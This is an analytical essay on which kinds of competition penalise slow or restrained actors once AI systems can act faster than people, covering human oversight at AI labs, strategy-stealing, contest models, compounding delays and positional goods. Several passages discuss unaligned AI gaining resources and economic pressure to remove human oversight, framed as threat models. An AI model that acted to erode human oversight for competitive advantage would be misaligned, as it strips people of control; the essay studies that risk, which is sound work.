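# Which kinds of competition penalise slow or restrained actors under advanced AI

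## Why slow decisions might cost influence, and why they might not

People, firms and governments can now hand decisions to AI systems that work far faster than any person. Some will hand over as much as the technology allows. Others will want to keep decisions at the speed of human thought and discussion, or refuse to use certain methods, and they will have to compete with rivals who do neither. How much influence they lose as a result depends a good deal on what they are competing for.

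Suppose two parties, Fast and Slow, have the same wealth and technology and equally good allies. Fast lets its AI act at once on whatever looks advantageous, while Slow requires its people to deliberate for a year before they commit to anything. In economics, a principal is a party on whose behalf an agent acts. Both parties are principals, and Slow is a slow principal because it keeps its decisions at human speed. If Slow ends up with less influence than Fast, the share it lost by waiting is its competitive penalty.

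### The case that waiting is costly

The companies building the most advanced AI offer the best present evidence, since they are automating their own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that a process runs only as fast as its slowest stage, and applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. If people keep a fraction h of the work and AI does the rest in almost no time, the whole process speeds up by a factor of at most 1/h. The limit is 10 if people keep a tenth of the work, 20 if they keep a twentieth, and 100 if they keep a hundredth. So the closer a company comes to full automation, the more it gains by removing the next human step. Anthropic reports that sessions of its AI model Claude spend around 80% of their time idle, waiting for a person.

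An idle session uses few resources, though, and one researcher can keep many open, so 80% waiting may reduce output by far less than 80%. Waiting also puts a company at a disadvantage only if its rivals wait less. According to Pistillo and colleagues, as of November 2026 people at these companies still set the broad direction of research and made the consequential go/no-go decisions, so the leading rivals were all slowed in much the same way. That is changing. Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. If one company dropped the human steps, the others might quickly be at a disadvantage. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), called a delay of at least six weeks in training the company's next model "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few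 months apart.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, expect the same pressure across the whole economy. They think AI will eventually make better and faster decisions about investment, supply chains and resource use, and that a firm with strict human oversight will then face a "significant competitive disadvantage", perhaps one it cannot survive. Investors would add to the pressure by favouring the firms that depend least on people, because a human expert takes years to train, while anyone with enough computing power can copy an AI system.

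Kulveit and colleagues argue from incentives and do not estimate the loss. Their argument also concerns firms in which people check the work. An owner might instead automate a firm completely, let it earn at full speed, and take as long as she likes to decide how to use the earnings. The argument against strict oversight does not show that this owner would fall behind.

### Copying the rival

The main reason for hope is that Slow's AI can keep working while Slow's people spend a year talking. If that AI invests, builds and defends as well as Fast's does, the two parties should end up level.

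The same reasoning works with larger numbers. Suppose an unaligned AI, whose goals are not those of any human principal, holds 1% of the world's resources and people hold the other 99%. Now suppose people divide into 99 equal groups, and each group uses aligned AI, which tries to do what its principals want, to gather influence the way the unaligned AI does. The 100 competitors differ only in what they would do with whatever they win, so each should expect about the same share, which leaves people with about 99%.

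Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit sum games* makes this argument precise. Each player chooses an action and receives a share of a prize. No share is negative and the shares always add up to 1, hence "unit-sum". The game is symmetric, so players who trade actions also trade shares. The shares may also depend on a fact about the environment that nobody knows. Taylor proves that, for any whole number k above 1, a coalition with at least (k − 1)/k of the players can secure at least (k − 1)/k of the expected shares whatever the unknown fact is, provided that it knows the other players' policies.

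In the proof, the large coalition copies its opponents. It splits into k − 1 teams, each as big as the opposing coalition, and every team draws its moves independently from the probability distribution that the opponents use. Any players left over do as they like. By symmetry, each team expects the same as the opponents, so the opponents cannot expect more than 1/k. Setting k to 100 gives the case of the 99 human groups, and setting it to 2 gives the case of Fast and Slow. The large coalition does not have to be better organised than its rival, because only the members of a single team need to act together.

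The guarantee rises in steps, and a coalition whose size falls between two steps can count only on the lower one. A commenter under Taylor's post noted that coalitions with almost two thirds of the players sometimes cannot get more than half. For example, suppose five people each start with a dollar and pick red or blue. Everyone in the larger group gives their dollar to the smaller group, whose members divide the money equally. Two allies agree that one of them will pick red and the other blue. If the remaining three all pick the same colour, they lose everything. The best they can do is split two against one, which leaves them with $2.50 between them, half the money, although they are three fifths of the players.

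Minorities have no comparable protection. In another of Taylor's games, each player names a number and the prize goes to those who named the most popular one. A majority that secretly agrees on a random number takes nearly all of the prize, because outsiders can match it only by luck. A slow party facing a united majority could lose badly in such a game, but acting faster would not help it.

The theorem's setting differs considerably from real competition. Its prize has a fixed size, whereas real rivals can enlarge the prize or destroy part of it. Taylor also points out that the best way to gather resources depends on a party's position, so a party cannot just copy what a rival does elsewhere. It would have to infer from the rival's conduct a general method for choosing a plan to suit the circumstances, and nobody has shown how to do that. The game also leaves out time, since everyone submits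 an action and the shares are then determined. The theorem does not cover a case where Slow submits nothing for a year, so Slow can rely on it only if an agent acts on its behalf from the first day.

### Influence to spend later

In game theory, a player "steals" a strategy by adopting one that the opponent could have used. The AI researcher Paul Christiano applied this idea to the long-run future in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). The assumption is that whatever an unaligned AI could do to gain influence over that future, a group of humans of similar size can do something analogous and capture about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can decide later what to use it for, which matters because people do not yet know what they want in the long run. Christiano offered the assumption as a premise for other arguments, not as an established fact, and proposed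 making it true as a goal for research.

The idea that one actor can match another's strategy is most plausible for gathering resources. Money, land, energy and computing power serve almost any purpose, so a good plan for collecting them looks much the same whoever follows it. *Can goodness compete?*, a 2025 talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, pictures a utilitarian competing with an AI that wants only to make paperclips. The utilitarian does everything the AI does until the very end, when the AI builds paperclips and the utilitarian builds something better. In the discussion under his own post, Christiano wrote that one natural strategy for a delegate is to get into a good position to influence the world and then ask the user what to do. He thought that even an AI that understood nothing about its user should do at least as well as it would by looking for a strategy that helps with a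 wide variety of long-term goals.

In the comments, Wei Dai doubted that a delegate could keep up on these terms. A rival AI plans directly towards its own final goal, while a delegate that defers to its user inherits the user's mistakes. If the delegate may take only steps that the user understands, it also cannot adopt a strategy too subtle for a human to follow. Christiano answered that the delegate does not have to watch and imitate its rival, because it runs whatever procedure the rival would run to find strategies. He added that it defers to a broad wish. An instruction to start a car company would be too narrow, but an instruction to make money and leave the user in control of it comes closer. He granted that an AI that learns only its user's narrow goals would probably not be competitive.

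Given that concession, Slow may keep its share if it lets AI choose the means at machine speed and lets its people decide the ends. If its people take a year to approve each investment, the warning from Kulveit and colleagues applies in full. Slow also faces other risks, since Christiano himself listed eleven ways the assumption could fail, including persuasion.

### Letting AI compete while people deliberate

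Christiano has since described the arrangement as decoupling deliberation from competition. Deliberation includes working out what one wants, learning about the world and settling disagreements, while competition includes making money, campaigning, advertising and fighting. People have always been able to separate the two a little by competing first and deliberating later, but years of competing change them. An agreed pause in competition would separate the two more cleanly, but it would have to halt fighting and any economic development that might give someone an edge later, which is a lot to ask of rivals.

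With aligned AI, nobody has to stop competing in order to deliberate. Fast and Slow each have an AI that earns resources, defends them and keeps its principals safe. Once Slow's people have decided what they want, they tell their AI how to use the resources it has gathered. After a while, their own efforts would add so little to the AI's that they would lose nothing by leaving the work to it.

Decoupling has drawbacks even when it works. Under competition, a community that reasons poorly in certain ways tends to lose ground to its neighbours, but under decoupling it would keep its resources however foolish its conclusions. Christiano finds this frightening and still favours decoupling on balance. Moving slowly may also make bargaining harder. As long as neither party knows who will come out stronger, both have reason to promise each other decent treatment. If they negotiate at human speed,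 the AIs may make one party clearly stronger before the two reach an agreement, and that party then has much less reason to sign.

Even if human workers cannot compete with AI, it doesn't follow that human values cannot. Carlsmith expects that in the long run biological humans will be the most efficient workers at almost nothing. But he separates labour from the values that direct it, and both from the things those values are about. When parents hire a security guard for their children, the parents supply the values, the guard supplies the labour, and the children are what the parents value. The parents don't have to be good at guarding. If human values can direct AI labour in the same way, human labour can lose its market value while human values keep their share of influence. Carlsmith thinks this picture has all sorts of problems, and doubts that good values would compete successfully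 with, for instance, value systems centred on growth for its own sake.

### What a delegate can win and keep

The parents can sleep because somebody else can guard the children, and because the children are still there in the morning. Slow is in a similar position. Delegation removes the penalty for slowness only where a delegate can win what is contested and keep it until the principal has decided.

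Slow's AI can buy a copper mine in January, then hold and run it while Slow's people take until December to agree on how to use the money. But if Slow and Fast are negotiating rules for a shared sea, Slow's AI cannot win good rules without knowing which rules Slow's people would consider good, and they are still discussing that. And if Fast can seize the mine in March, Slow's claim lasts only as long as its AI can defend it.

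Delegating to an AI helps a restrained principal, one that refuses to use some effective means, less than it helps a slow one. An AI can run the copper mine while its slow owners think. But if a merchant who will not lie to customers competes with one who will, an AI that lies for the honest merchant is no longer a faithful delegate. Carlsmith accordingly distinguishes the disadvantage of having to point an AI at any given set of values from the disadvantage that comes from the content of those values. Better alignment techniques can shrink the first but not the second, which for the merchant depends on how many sales a lie would have won.

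Slowness and restraint are sometimes hard to separate. If a principal needs a year to work out whether a profitable plan would cause too much suffering, a careful delegate has to leave the plan alone in the meantime, so for that year the principal competes as if it had already refused. Restraint can also cause delay, as when a government refuses to let a machine decide to open fire. AI can do much of the surrounding work at full speed, but the delay at the moment of firing remains because the rule forbids delegating that decision.

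## How to measure the penalty for slowness or restraint

A party that insists on human decisions may be at a severe disadvantage on a battlefield and at none when it buys a house. The penalty depends on the arena, meaning any setting in which several parties compete for the same thing under the same rules. Two short formulas make arenas easier to compare. One gives the chance that a slightly weaker party beats its rival, and the other gives the share of wealth that an owner loses by leaving it idle.

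### How much a small weakness matters

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, describes competitive pressure as the slope of a party's chance of winning plotted against its investment in winning, while its rival's investment stays the same. The slope is flat in a pure lottery, where nothing the party does changes its chance, and for a party so far ahead or behind that more effort makes no difference. It is steepest when the rivals are level and investment reliably improves performance. As pressure rises, Dafoe expects some parties to drop out and the rest to put more into winning and less into other things they value.

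Economists often use a formula for this curve that Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980, in work on the money people spend to obtain political favours. If one side makes an effort x and the other an effort y, the first side wins with probability

p = x^r / (x^r + y^r)

Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, points out that p can also stand for the share of the prize that a party gets, which suits markets better than it suits all-or-nothing fights. The exponent r is the contest's decisiveness, meaning how much a small advantage in effort or skill raises the chance of winning. At r = 0, each side has an even chance whatever it does. Jia, Skaperdas and Vaidya, in *Contest Functions*, treat r as a measure of noise. Luck matters less as r rises, and in the limit the side with the greater effort always wins.

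*Technologies of Conflict* (Jia and Skaperdas, 2011) describes a contest in which effort produces independent attempts and only each party's best attempt counts. Every attempt is equally likely to be the best overall, so a party's chance of winning is its share of all the attempts. If doubling the effort doubles the number of attempts, r is 1, and if it quadruples them, r is 2.

Suppose Slow and Fast spend the same amount, but Slow's effort is 10% less effective, perhaps because its decisions arrive a little late. Slow could also be a restrained AI developer. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes developers dividing their resources between performance, which helps them win, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. If a developer spends a tenth of its budget on safety and an otherwise equal rival spends nothing on safety, then x = 0.9y.

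| Decisiveness (r) | Slow's chance of winning at 90% effectiveness | What 1% more effort adds to an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | nothing |
| 1 | 47% | 0.25 points |
| 5 | 37% | 1.2 points |
| 20 | 11% | 5 points |

The right-hand column shows Dafoe's slope at the point where the rivals are level. Slow has the same handicap in every row, but its penalty ranges from zero to 39 percentage points.

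Some restraints are not a handicap. People pay extra for safe baby products, so a manufacturer that refuses to cut corners may gain customers. Dafoe replies that this kind of safety is part of competing well. Competition erodes the safety that does not help a party win.

Researchers have measured r directly in a few games. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (2021) reports that when AI agents learned to play the simple board game Hex, an agent with twice its opponent's computing power won about two thirds of the time. That is r = 1, since 2/(2 + 1) is two thirds. The paper suggests that each agent may in effect have a pool of strategies proportional in size to its computing power, and that the agent that picks the better strategy wins.

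Chess-style Elo ratings give another way to estimate r. As *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) explains, a rating is a logarithm of playing strength, so a 400-point lead means ten times the strength and about ten wins in eleven games. Doubling a player's strength adds 120 points. If each doubling of a player's thinking time also adds 120 points, r for thinking time is 1, and if it adds 60, r is one half.

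Estimates are much less reliable outside games. Jia and Skaperdas found little research that estimates such formulas for war. Morale and intelligence are hard to quantify, and a commander who is already losing may hold back troops, so it is hard to tell whether weak effort caused the defeat or the reverse. For most arenas, r is therefore a matter of judgement, and we can tell 1 from 20 but not 4 from 6.

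Repetition also affects the penalty. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) models a contest as a sequence of battles that together decide a single prize. If Slow has a 47% chance in each of 101 battles and the prize goes to whoever wins the most, Slow gets it about 30% of the time, as though r were about 8. If each battle had its own small prize, Slow would win about 47% of the prizes. A market with thousands of separate customers can therefore penalise a slightly weaker firm much less than a single tender decided on points.

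Under Tullock's formula, a side that makes no effort gets nothing, however little effort its rival makes. Hirshleifer thought this unrealistic, because victors rarely find and extract everything. He proposed a formula that depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. In one of his examples, a side that values the prize at 400 spends about 66, while a side that values it at 100 spends nothing but still keeps 6.7% of the prize. He expected the ratio formula to fit conflicts on open ground with full information, and the difference formula to fit conflicts with refuges, poor information and tired victors. A party that has to pause is therefore much better off in a conflict where it has a refuge.

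### What rivals spend on winning

So far the two sides' efforts have been given, but rivals usually choose how hard to compete. Let the prize be worth V and let a unit of effort cost one dollar. A little calculus turns Tullock's formula into a slope of r × p(1 − p)/x. Each side keeps spending until one more dollar raises its expected winnings by exactly one dollar, so that

V × r × p(1 − p)/x = 1

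Equal rivals have p = ½, so each spends x = rV/4 and the pair spends rV/2. That is half the prize at r = 1 and all of it at r = 2. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) proves that they spend the whole prize in every contest with r of 2 or more. A contest for a fixed prize is zero-sum, because whatever one party gains another loses. Once the spending is counted, it can be negative-sum, leaving less to share than before. Competition is positive-sum when it enlarges the total, as when rival firms find cheaper ways to make things.

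*The theory of contests* (Corchón) proves that two parties who value the prize equally and face the same costs spend the same amount, even if one side's effort counts for less. Slow's 47% chance of winning at r = 1 therefore still holds when both sides choose their budgets freely. The figures for r = 5 and r = 20 instead fit sides whose budgets are already settled, such as two armies in the field. When budgets are chosen freely and r is above 2, equal rivals have no stable level of spending, and each has to vary its spending unpredictably. In the extreme case, where the greater effective effort always wins and the loser pays too, a side that is 10% less effective stays out one time in ten and still wins 45% of the time. On average, it expects to break even, while its rival expects a net gain of a tenth of the prize.

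Extra rivals make things worse for a weak party, because matching the others' effort is no longer its best choice. Corchón considers three rivals whose chances at equal effort would be 37.5%, 37.5% and 25%. When they choose their own efforts, the chances become 43%, 43% and 14%. By the same formula, a party that is 10% less effective than each of ten equal rivals does best to make no effort, even at r = 1. Extra rivals can also reduce the share of resources that firms put into safety. In UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, Dziuda, an associate professor at the University of Chicago, describes a model of a technology race in which each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed and a smaller share into safety as more firms enter.

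A party that stays out of a contest may lose less than it seems to, because it also avoids the expense of competing. When r = 1, two equal rivals each expect to win half the prize, V, and spend a quarter of V, so a party that stays out gives up a quarter of V, not half. Ten equal rivals each expect to win a tenth of V and spend nine hundredths, so staying out gives up only a hundredth. When r = 2, two equal rivals each expect no net gain, so a party loses nothing by staying out, provided that the winner can't use the prize against it afterwards.

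Hirshleifer (1991) argues in *The Paradox of Power* that poorer parties have reason to put a larger share of their resources into a struggle than richer ones do, so they often improve their relative position. The richer side extends its lead only when the conflict is decisive enough.

### The cost of starting late

An investor can lose ground without having any particular opponent. Suppose everyone's wealth grows at a rate g, compounded continuously, and Slow leaves its capital idle for T years before investing it on the same terms as everyone else. After t years, total wealth has grown by a factor of e^(gt) and Slow's by e^(g(t−T)). Dividing one by the other shows that Slow keeps a fraction

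e^(−gT)

of its original share, and it never makes up the difference.

At 5% growth, a year's delay leaves Slow with about 95% of its share, and at 30% growth with about 74%. If output doubled every month, a year's delay would leave Slow with 1/4096 of its share, and a week's delay would reduce its share by about 15%. When growth speeds up, as in superexponential growth, g stands for the average rate over the delay. The formula assumes that Slow is small. A large holder loses somewhat less, because its idle capital also slows the growth of the total. If Slow and Fast each own half of everything, a year's delay at 30% growth takes Slow from 50% to about 43%, rather than the 37% the formula gives.

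Slow loses share by leaving its capital idle. An owner can instead deliberate while the money sits in an index fund, which holds shares in every company on a list. If the fund earns the same return as everyone else's capital, T and the penalty are both zero, even if output doubles every month.

Restraint keeps reducing an actor's share for as long as it lasts, whereas a delay reduces it once. Suppose Slow invests at once but refuses some profitable lines of business, and so earns one percentage point a year less than everyone else. After T years it keeps e^(−0.01T) of its original share, which is 90% after ten years and 61% after fifty. A one-year delay at 30% growth would reduce its share by 26%, and a permanent one-point restraint takes about thirty years to reduce it by the same amount.

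### What to check in an arena

Six questions bring these results together.

1. **Is the prize fixed?** If one party's gain has to be another's loss, a weaker party loses in proportion. If the total can grow, it may do well in absolute terms while its share shrinks.
2. **How decisive is the contest?** The higher r is, the more a given handicap costs. A long series of battles for one prize acts like a higher r.
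3. **Do rivals set the clock?** Slowness is harmless up to a deadline that leaves enough time to think. It is dangerous when the contest ends as soon as the fastest party is ready.
4. **Are the results irreversible?** A party that can try again next year has lost a year's prize. A party that cannot has lost all the later ones too.
5. **How much spillover is there?** Spillover is the extent to which winning one arena lets the winner take what others hold elsewhere.
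6. **Can a delegate compete?** As with the copper mine, a slow principal needs an AI that can win the prize and hold it, and a restrained one needs an AI that can do so by permitted means.

Spillover can outweigh everything else on the list. Suppose that Slow and Fast each own 45% of everything, and the remaining 10% goes to the winner of a single contest at r = 20, where Slow is 10% less effective. Slow can expect to end up with about 46% of the total. If the winner can also seize half of what the loser owns elsewhere, Slow can expect only about 28%, even though its chance of winning the contest is the same.

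Whether the prize is fixed depends partly on what people want from a technology. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares AI developers whose spending on computing power rises exponentially with developers on a constant budget, who still benefit from better chips and algorithms. It proves that the gap between them eventually shrinks to nothing on any measure with a ceiling, such as the percentage of test questions a model gets right. On many measures without a ceiling, the gap lasts. In the paper's hypothetical example, one software engineer checks an AI's code at regular intervals and wants it to be correct, so she notices less and less difference between cheap and expensive models. Another wants to hand over the longest possible task and keeps gaining from bigger models.

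In a contest, the performance needed to win has no upper limit, because the opponent is also improving. If Fast's computing power doubles relative to Slow's every year and r is 1, Slow's chance of winning falls from a half to a third after one year, a fifth after two, and about 0.1% after ten. Tools that are good enough for a restrained party's own work can therefore leave it with almost no chance in a contest.

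### Trying the questions on familiar cases

The questions should lead to sensible answers in cases where the answers are already known. For example, each player has a few minutes for the whole game in blitz chess, but days for each move in correspondence chess.

| | Fixed prize? | Decisiveness | Who sets the clock? | Can the loser recover? | Spillover | Can a delegate compete? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
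| Blitz chess | Yes | High between unequal players | The rules, in minutes | Yes, in the next game | None | If the rules allow an engine |
| Correspondence chess | Yes | High between unequal players | The rules, in days | Yes, in the next game | None | If the rules allow an engine |
| Patent race | Mostly | About 1 | The fastest rival | When the patent expires | Sometimes large | Usually |
| Sealed-bid auction | Yes | Total | The seller's deadline | By buying from the winner | Usually little | Yes, with a price limit |
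| Land title | Nothing to win | None | Nobody | Nothing lost | None | Yes, as a manager |

A player who needs an hour for every move loses every blitz game on time, however good the moves are, but suffers no penalty in correspondence chess. The board, pieces and prize are the same in both, so the difference is due to the clock. The player's slowness would stop mattering in blitz if the rules let an engine play instead, because the engine needs no instructions from its owner about what counts as winning.

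A player who refuses an engine while the opponent uses one is at a serious disadvantage at either speed, and extra days don't help much because the opponent's engine can use them too. In Hex, with r = 1, an agent with a thousandth of its opponent's computing power would win about one game in a thousand.

In a simple model of a patent race, each laboratory has a constant chance per month of making the discovery, in proportion to its effort. A laboratory's chance of being first is then its share of the combined effort, which is Tullock's formula with r = 1. *Essays on the Theory of Conflict* generalises this result to a contest that runs in rounds until somebody passes a threshold. Being 10% less effective lowers a laboratory's chance of winning only slightly, but starting late can lower it a lot. If either laboratory working alone would need two years on average, and Slow deliberates for a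 year after Fast begins, Slow's chance of being first is about 30%. If AI cuts the average to two months, the same delay leaves Slow a chance of about 0.1%, because Fast will almost certainly have made the discovery before Slow starts.

Slow can avoid most of this by letting its AI start the research at once. A patent doesn't oblige its owner to use the invention, so Slow's people can decide whether to use it after they have won. The AI still has to wait if they are unsure whether anyone should make the discovery, as they might be with a dangerous pathogen.

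A contest can be perfectly decisive without penalising slowness. In a sealed-bid auction, the highest bid always wins, so an offer 10% below a rival's has no chance. But if bids are due in thirty days, a bidder who takes twenty-nine days to decide is no worse off than one who decides in a second. Losers in an ordinary auction also keep their money, unlike losers in Tullock's contest. If the deadline comes too soon, Slow's AI can bid up to the item's resale value and sell it later if Slow doesn't want it. Restraint is a greater disadvantage here than slowness. A bidder who refuses to run a mine dangerously will expect less profit from it, bid less, and lose to a less scrupulous bidder whenever that difference decides the auction.

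Land with a secure title is hardly an arena. A neighbour who thinks a thousand times faster than the owner gains none of the field as a result. An owner who takes a year to decide what to build loses at most a year's rent, and not even that if an agent lets the field to a farmer in the meantime. Corchón makes the same distinction between much of economics, which studies people who trade things that clearly belong to them, and the theory of contests, which studies people who fight over who owns things. But if somebody challenges the title in court, the field becomes a prize, the legal bills become x and y, and the owner can take only as long to decide as the court's timetable allows.

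## Positional goods and relative status

A positional good is one whose value depends on how much a person has relative to others. Being the biggest landowner in a village is an example. A secure title protects a landowner's field, but she still loses that position if a neighbour buys a larger one. Holding back seems especially harmful when such goods are at stake, because a party can lose them by keeping only what it has while others gain more.

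### What makes a good positional

The economist Fred Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976) but didn't define it precisely. In *What is a positional good?*, Tyssedal (2025) infers from Hirsch's examples that he meant scarce goods whose supply can grow little or not at all without a loss of quality. Some of the limits are physical, since nobody can produce another Old Master. Others are social, since a status symbol stops working once everybody has one, and each tourist who finds an undiscovered village makes it better known. Hirsch called these goods positional because people get them through their position in some other ranking, as when three attractive jobs go to the three best-qualified applicants or two houses in a sought-after street go to the two highest bidders.

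In *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses* (2005), the economist Robert Frank asks readers to choose between two worlds. In one, they have a 4,000-square-foot house and everyone else has 6,000 square feet. In the other, they have 3,000 and everyone else has 2,000. Most people say they would take the smaller house. But when the choice is between four weeks of holiday while others get six and two weeks while others get one, most take the four weeks. Frank therefore calls housing positional and holiday time nonpositional, though he grants that absolute and relative amounts both matter in each case.

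The two definitions pick out different goods. Seafront land has a fixed supply, but people mostly enjoy it for the sea. People judge a house by the ones around it, even though builders can put up more. Both definitions cover the top place in any ranking, since there can be only one best house. Tyssedal also discusses the philosophers Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift, who apply the term to things like legal representation, whose worth depends on what the other side has.

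A good can be scarce without being positional. People have to pay for phones, but factories can keep making more. Zero-sum games can also involve goods that aren't positional. When four friends play poker, one player's winnings are the others' losses, but $100 buys the winner the same groceries however much the others have left.

A contest over a positional good isn't always zero-sum. Hirsch called it zero-sum, but Tyssedal points out that a developer can sometimes add a few houses to a leafy suburb without spoiling it. More often the contest is negative-sum. If all the applicants for three jobs spend two more years at university, the same three people get the jobs and everybody has lost two years. But the extra study may also make the applicants better at their work, which is why Hirsch's son Donald argues in *Note Biografiche* that education is only partly positional.

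### Why holding back might cost rank

The argument for a penalty goes like this:

1. The number of places in a ranking is fixed.
2. So when one party rises, another has to fall.
3. So a party that holds back while others press on loses rank, even if nothing else about it changes.
4. So competition penalises restraint, although everybody would gain if all held back together.

Suppose two neighbours have equal houses, and each could work longer hours to pay for an extension. The extra work lowers well-being by 2 points more than the extra room raises it. Having the larger house adds 5 points and having the smaller one takes away 5. If one neighbour extends, he gains 3 points and the other loses 5. If both extend, the houses are equal again and each neighbour is down 2. Each is 3 points better off extending whatever the other does, but both would prefer that neither extended.

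A single ranking has a fixed number of places. Omary (2026) argues in *Why Humans Care More About Rank Than Riches* that people can create wealth, but anyone who moves up in rank pushes somebody else down. However, people belong to many rankings and can start new ones. An accountant who earns less than her colleagues may be the best chess player in town, so she can stop competing on income and keep her standing among people who care about chess. That stops helping her once people in different rankings compete for the same scarce thing. If she and her richest colleague both want the last house on the seafront, the seller will look only at their bids.

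An actor that holds back loses rank only if a rival overtakes it. If its wealth grows one percentage point a year more slowly than its nearest rival's, a 5% lead lasts about five years and a tenfold lead about 230.

The effect of losing rank depends on what the party wants to buy. Suppose Slow's wealth doubles while everyone else's quadruples, and everyone keeps spending the same fraction of wealth on seafront land. The price of the land roughly quadruples, so Slow can afford only half as much of it as before. But Slow can afford at least twice as many shirts, if machines have kept shirts from getting more expensive. Slow's share of total wealth has halved, but this leaves it worse off only if it wants things whose supply cannot grow.

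Frank adds that a race arises only if position matters more for some goods than for others. If people compared holidays as keenly as houses, a neighbour who gave up holidays to build an extension would lose as much standing as he gained.

The weakest step in the argument is the claim that everybody would gain from joint restraint. Hopkins, in *Cardinal Sins?*, models people who care about how far ahead or behind they are, as well as their rank. Without coordination, they mostly consume more than they would if they didn't care about status, as Frank's argument predicts. But the pattern of spending that maximises total welfare can leave the rich worse off than the race did. Their spending harms the people below them, much as a factory harms others by polluting a river, and the welfare-maximising pattern corrects this at their expense. Similarly, if only one of the two neighbours could afford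 an extension, he would expect to end up 3 points ahead, so he would have no reason to sign a pact against building unless somebody compensated him.

### Whether people pay for rank

All of this assumes that competitors value rank. Solnick and Hemenway (1998), in *Is more always better?*, tested this with a survey that asked people to choose between a higher absolute income and a lower one that was above other people's. Many chose the lower income. How much people care about rank depends on the good, as Frank's argument requires. Overcoming Bias' *Mea Culpa* quotes a 2007 study of a random sample of Swedes, for whom income and cars were highly positional but leisure and car safety were not.

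Respondents to such surveys don't actually give anything up, and hypothetical worlds are hard to picture. *Is relative income of overriding importance for individuals?* argues that the answers depend on the survey's design and on how much respondents know, and that people's actual choices show concern for real income rather than relative income.

Evidence from people's actual lives also suggests that rank matters, though less strongly than surveys about imaginary worlds do. *Neighbors as Negatives* (Luttmer, 2004) used interviews with about 10,000 Americans, most of whom answered in 1987–88 and again in 1992–94. It compared their self-reported happiness, on a seven-point scale, with average earnings in their district, which typically had around 150,000 inhabitants. In the simplest comparison, people with twice the household income reported being about 0.14 points happier, and people in districts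 with twice the average income reported being about 0.14 points less happy.

To check whether happier people choose to live in poorer places, Luttmer compared the same people at the two dates. The estimate stayed about the same size but became less certain. He also tested whether people in rich districts use a stricter standard when they call themselves happy. He looked at measures that are less affected by such standards, such as how often people worried about money, and concluded that changing standards did not explain the result. The effect was stronger among people who socialised with their neighbours, and it came almost entirely from neighbours with the same level of education, which fits the idea that people compete for status in many separate hierarchies.

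In Luttmer's more careful estimates, a household's own income raises its happiness more than its neighbours' income lowers it, though the difference is not statistically significant. If the difference is real, a rise in everybody's income still makes people somewhat happier. His data also concern feelings, and a household can resent its neighbours' new cars without losing any influence over its own affairs.

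*Status Goods* (Bursztyn, Ferman and colleagues, 2017) reports an experiment in which an Indonesian bank offered 835 customers a credit card upgrade. One group was offered a platinum card, which was dark purple with its name in large letters across the front. The other group was offered the same benefits at the same price on an ordinary-looking card. In the first group 21.0% accepted, compared with 13.7% in the second. When the bank called people who had refused the plain card and offered them a 25% discount, acceptance rose by only 3.7 points, so the platinum card's look had a larger effect than the discount. J-PAL's *The Demand for Status Goods in Indonesia* reports the researchers' estimate that the average customer would pay about $15.50 a year for the status alone.

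A second experiment tested whether one person's gain in status is another's loss. The bank offered 93 platinum customers a more expensive diamond card with no extra benefits. Of those told only about the new card, 22% took it. Of those also told that the bank had lowered the income requirement for platinum, 41% did, even though their own cards worked as well as before. With only 93 customers, the true size of the effect could be quite different.

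People may value exclusivity even when they have nobody to impress. In *What will be scarce?*, the economist Alex Imas describes one of his experiments, in which anonymous bidders offered roughly twice as much for a product once they learned that a random group of others would be unable to get it.

One way to escape status competition is to care less about status. Dellanna (2026) argues in *Inequality and the competence gap* that people often chase status as a short cut to friendship and love, and that cheap AI coaching could help them get those directly. Bursztyn and colleagues found some evidence that the desire for status can change. They asked some of 405 online participants to write about an achievement that made them proud, and those participants then showed less interest in gift certificates for luxury brands. The same exercise with 167 bank customers gave a result in the same direction,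 but the sample was too small to be conclusive.

Frank replies that envy is not the main cause of these races, because many real rewards depend on relative spending. A family that spends less on housing than others in its community may have to send its children to below-average schools, and a country less well armed than its rival may lose its independence. Tyssedal draws on Hirsch to make a similar point, that people who don't care about status will still bid against each other for a stretch of coast. Not caring about status can therefore save a restrained party money on status symbols such as a platinum card, but it can't secure land on the coast or protect that party from a better-armed neighbour.

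### Races that an agreement can stop

Carlsmith separates two ways competition can go wrong. It can leave every party worse off than an available alternative, as when rival countries build huge arsenals that cancel out. All of them would prefer smaller arsenals and the savings, so a binding agreement can solve the problem. Competition can also favour one side's values. Carlsmith's example is an imagined agent, the locust, that wants only to consume resources as fast as possible. If burning up one galaxy gets locusts to the next one slightly sooner, they gain an advantage over anybody who wanted to use the galaxy for something else. Nobody can bargain them out of it, because consuming resources is what they want. The usual answer is to stop such agents from arising or growing powerful, but Carlsmith finds the amount of control this might take frightening in itself.

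Most positional races could be fixed by agreement. A ban on extensions would save each of the two equal neighbours 2 points and leave their ranks unchanged. For this reason, Frank uses the arms race as his model and proposes taxing positional spending as governments charge polluters. Somebody would have to enforce the ban, because each neighbour would do 3 points better by secretly building. Carlsmith calls coordination easier said than done, but sees some hope that better technology will make it easier.

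An agreement to limit a race for status works only if the parties want something besides rank. Suppose two neighbours cared only about who had the larger house, and not about the hours they worked to pay for it. Any change that pleased one would displease the other, so no agreement could leave both better off than the race does. A party that wants superiority for its own sake, and expects to win it, is hard to bargain with because a rival can offer it nothing except the rank they are fighting over. People and governments usually want many other things, such as leisure and money for schools, and these give negotiators something to trade.

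An agreement to compete less may also leave one side's disadvantage in place. If all the applicants for a job agree to study less, the one who won't lie on the form still loses to the one who will. They could agree to ban lying too, but the liar has good reason to refuse if lying keeps him ahead. This part of the competition is similar to the locust case, since the honest applicant loses because of his values.

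### Rank when material goods are cheap

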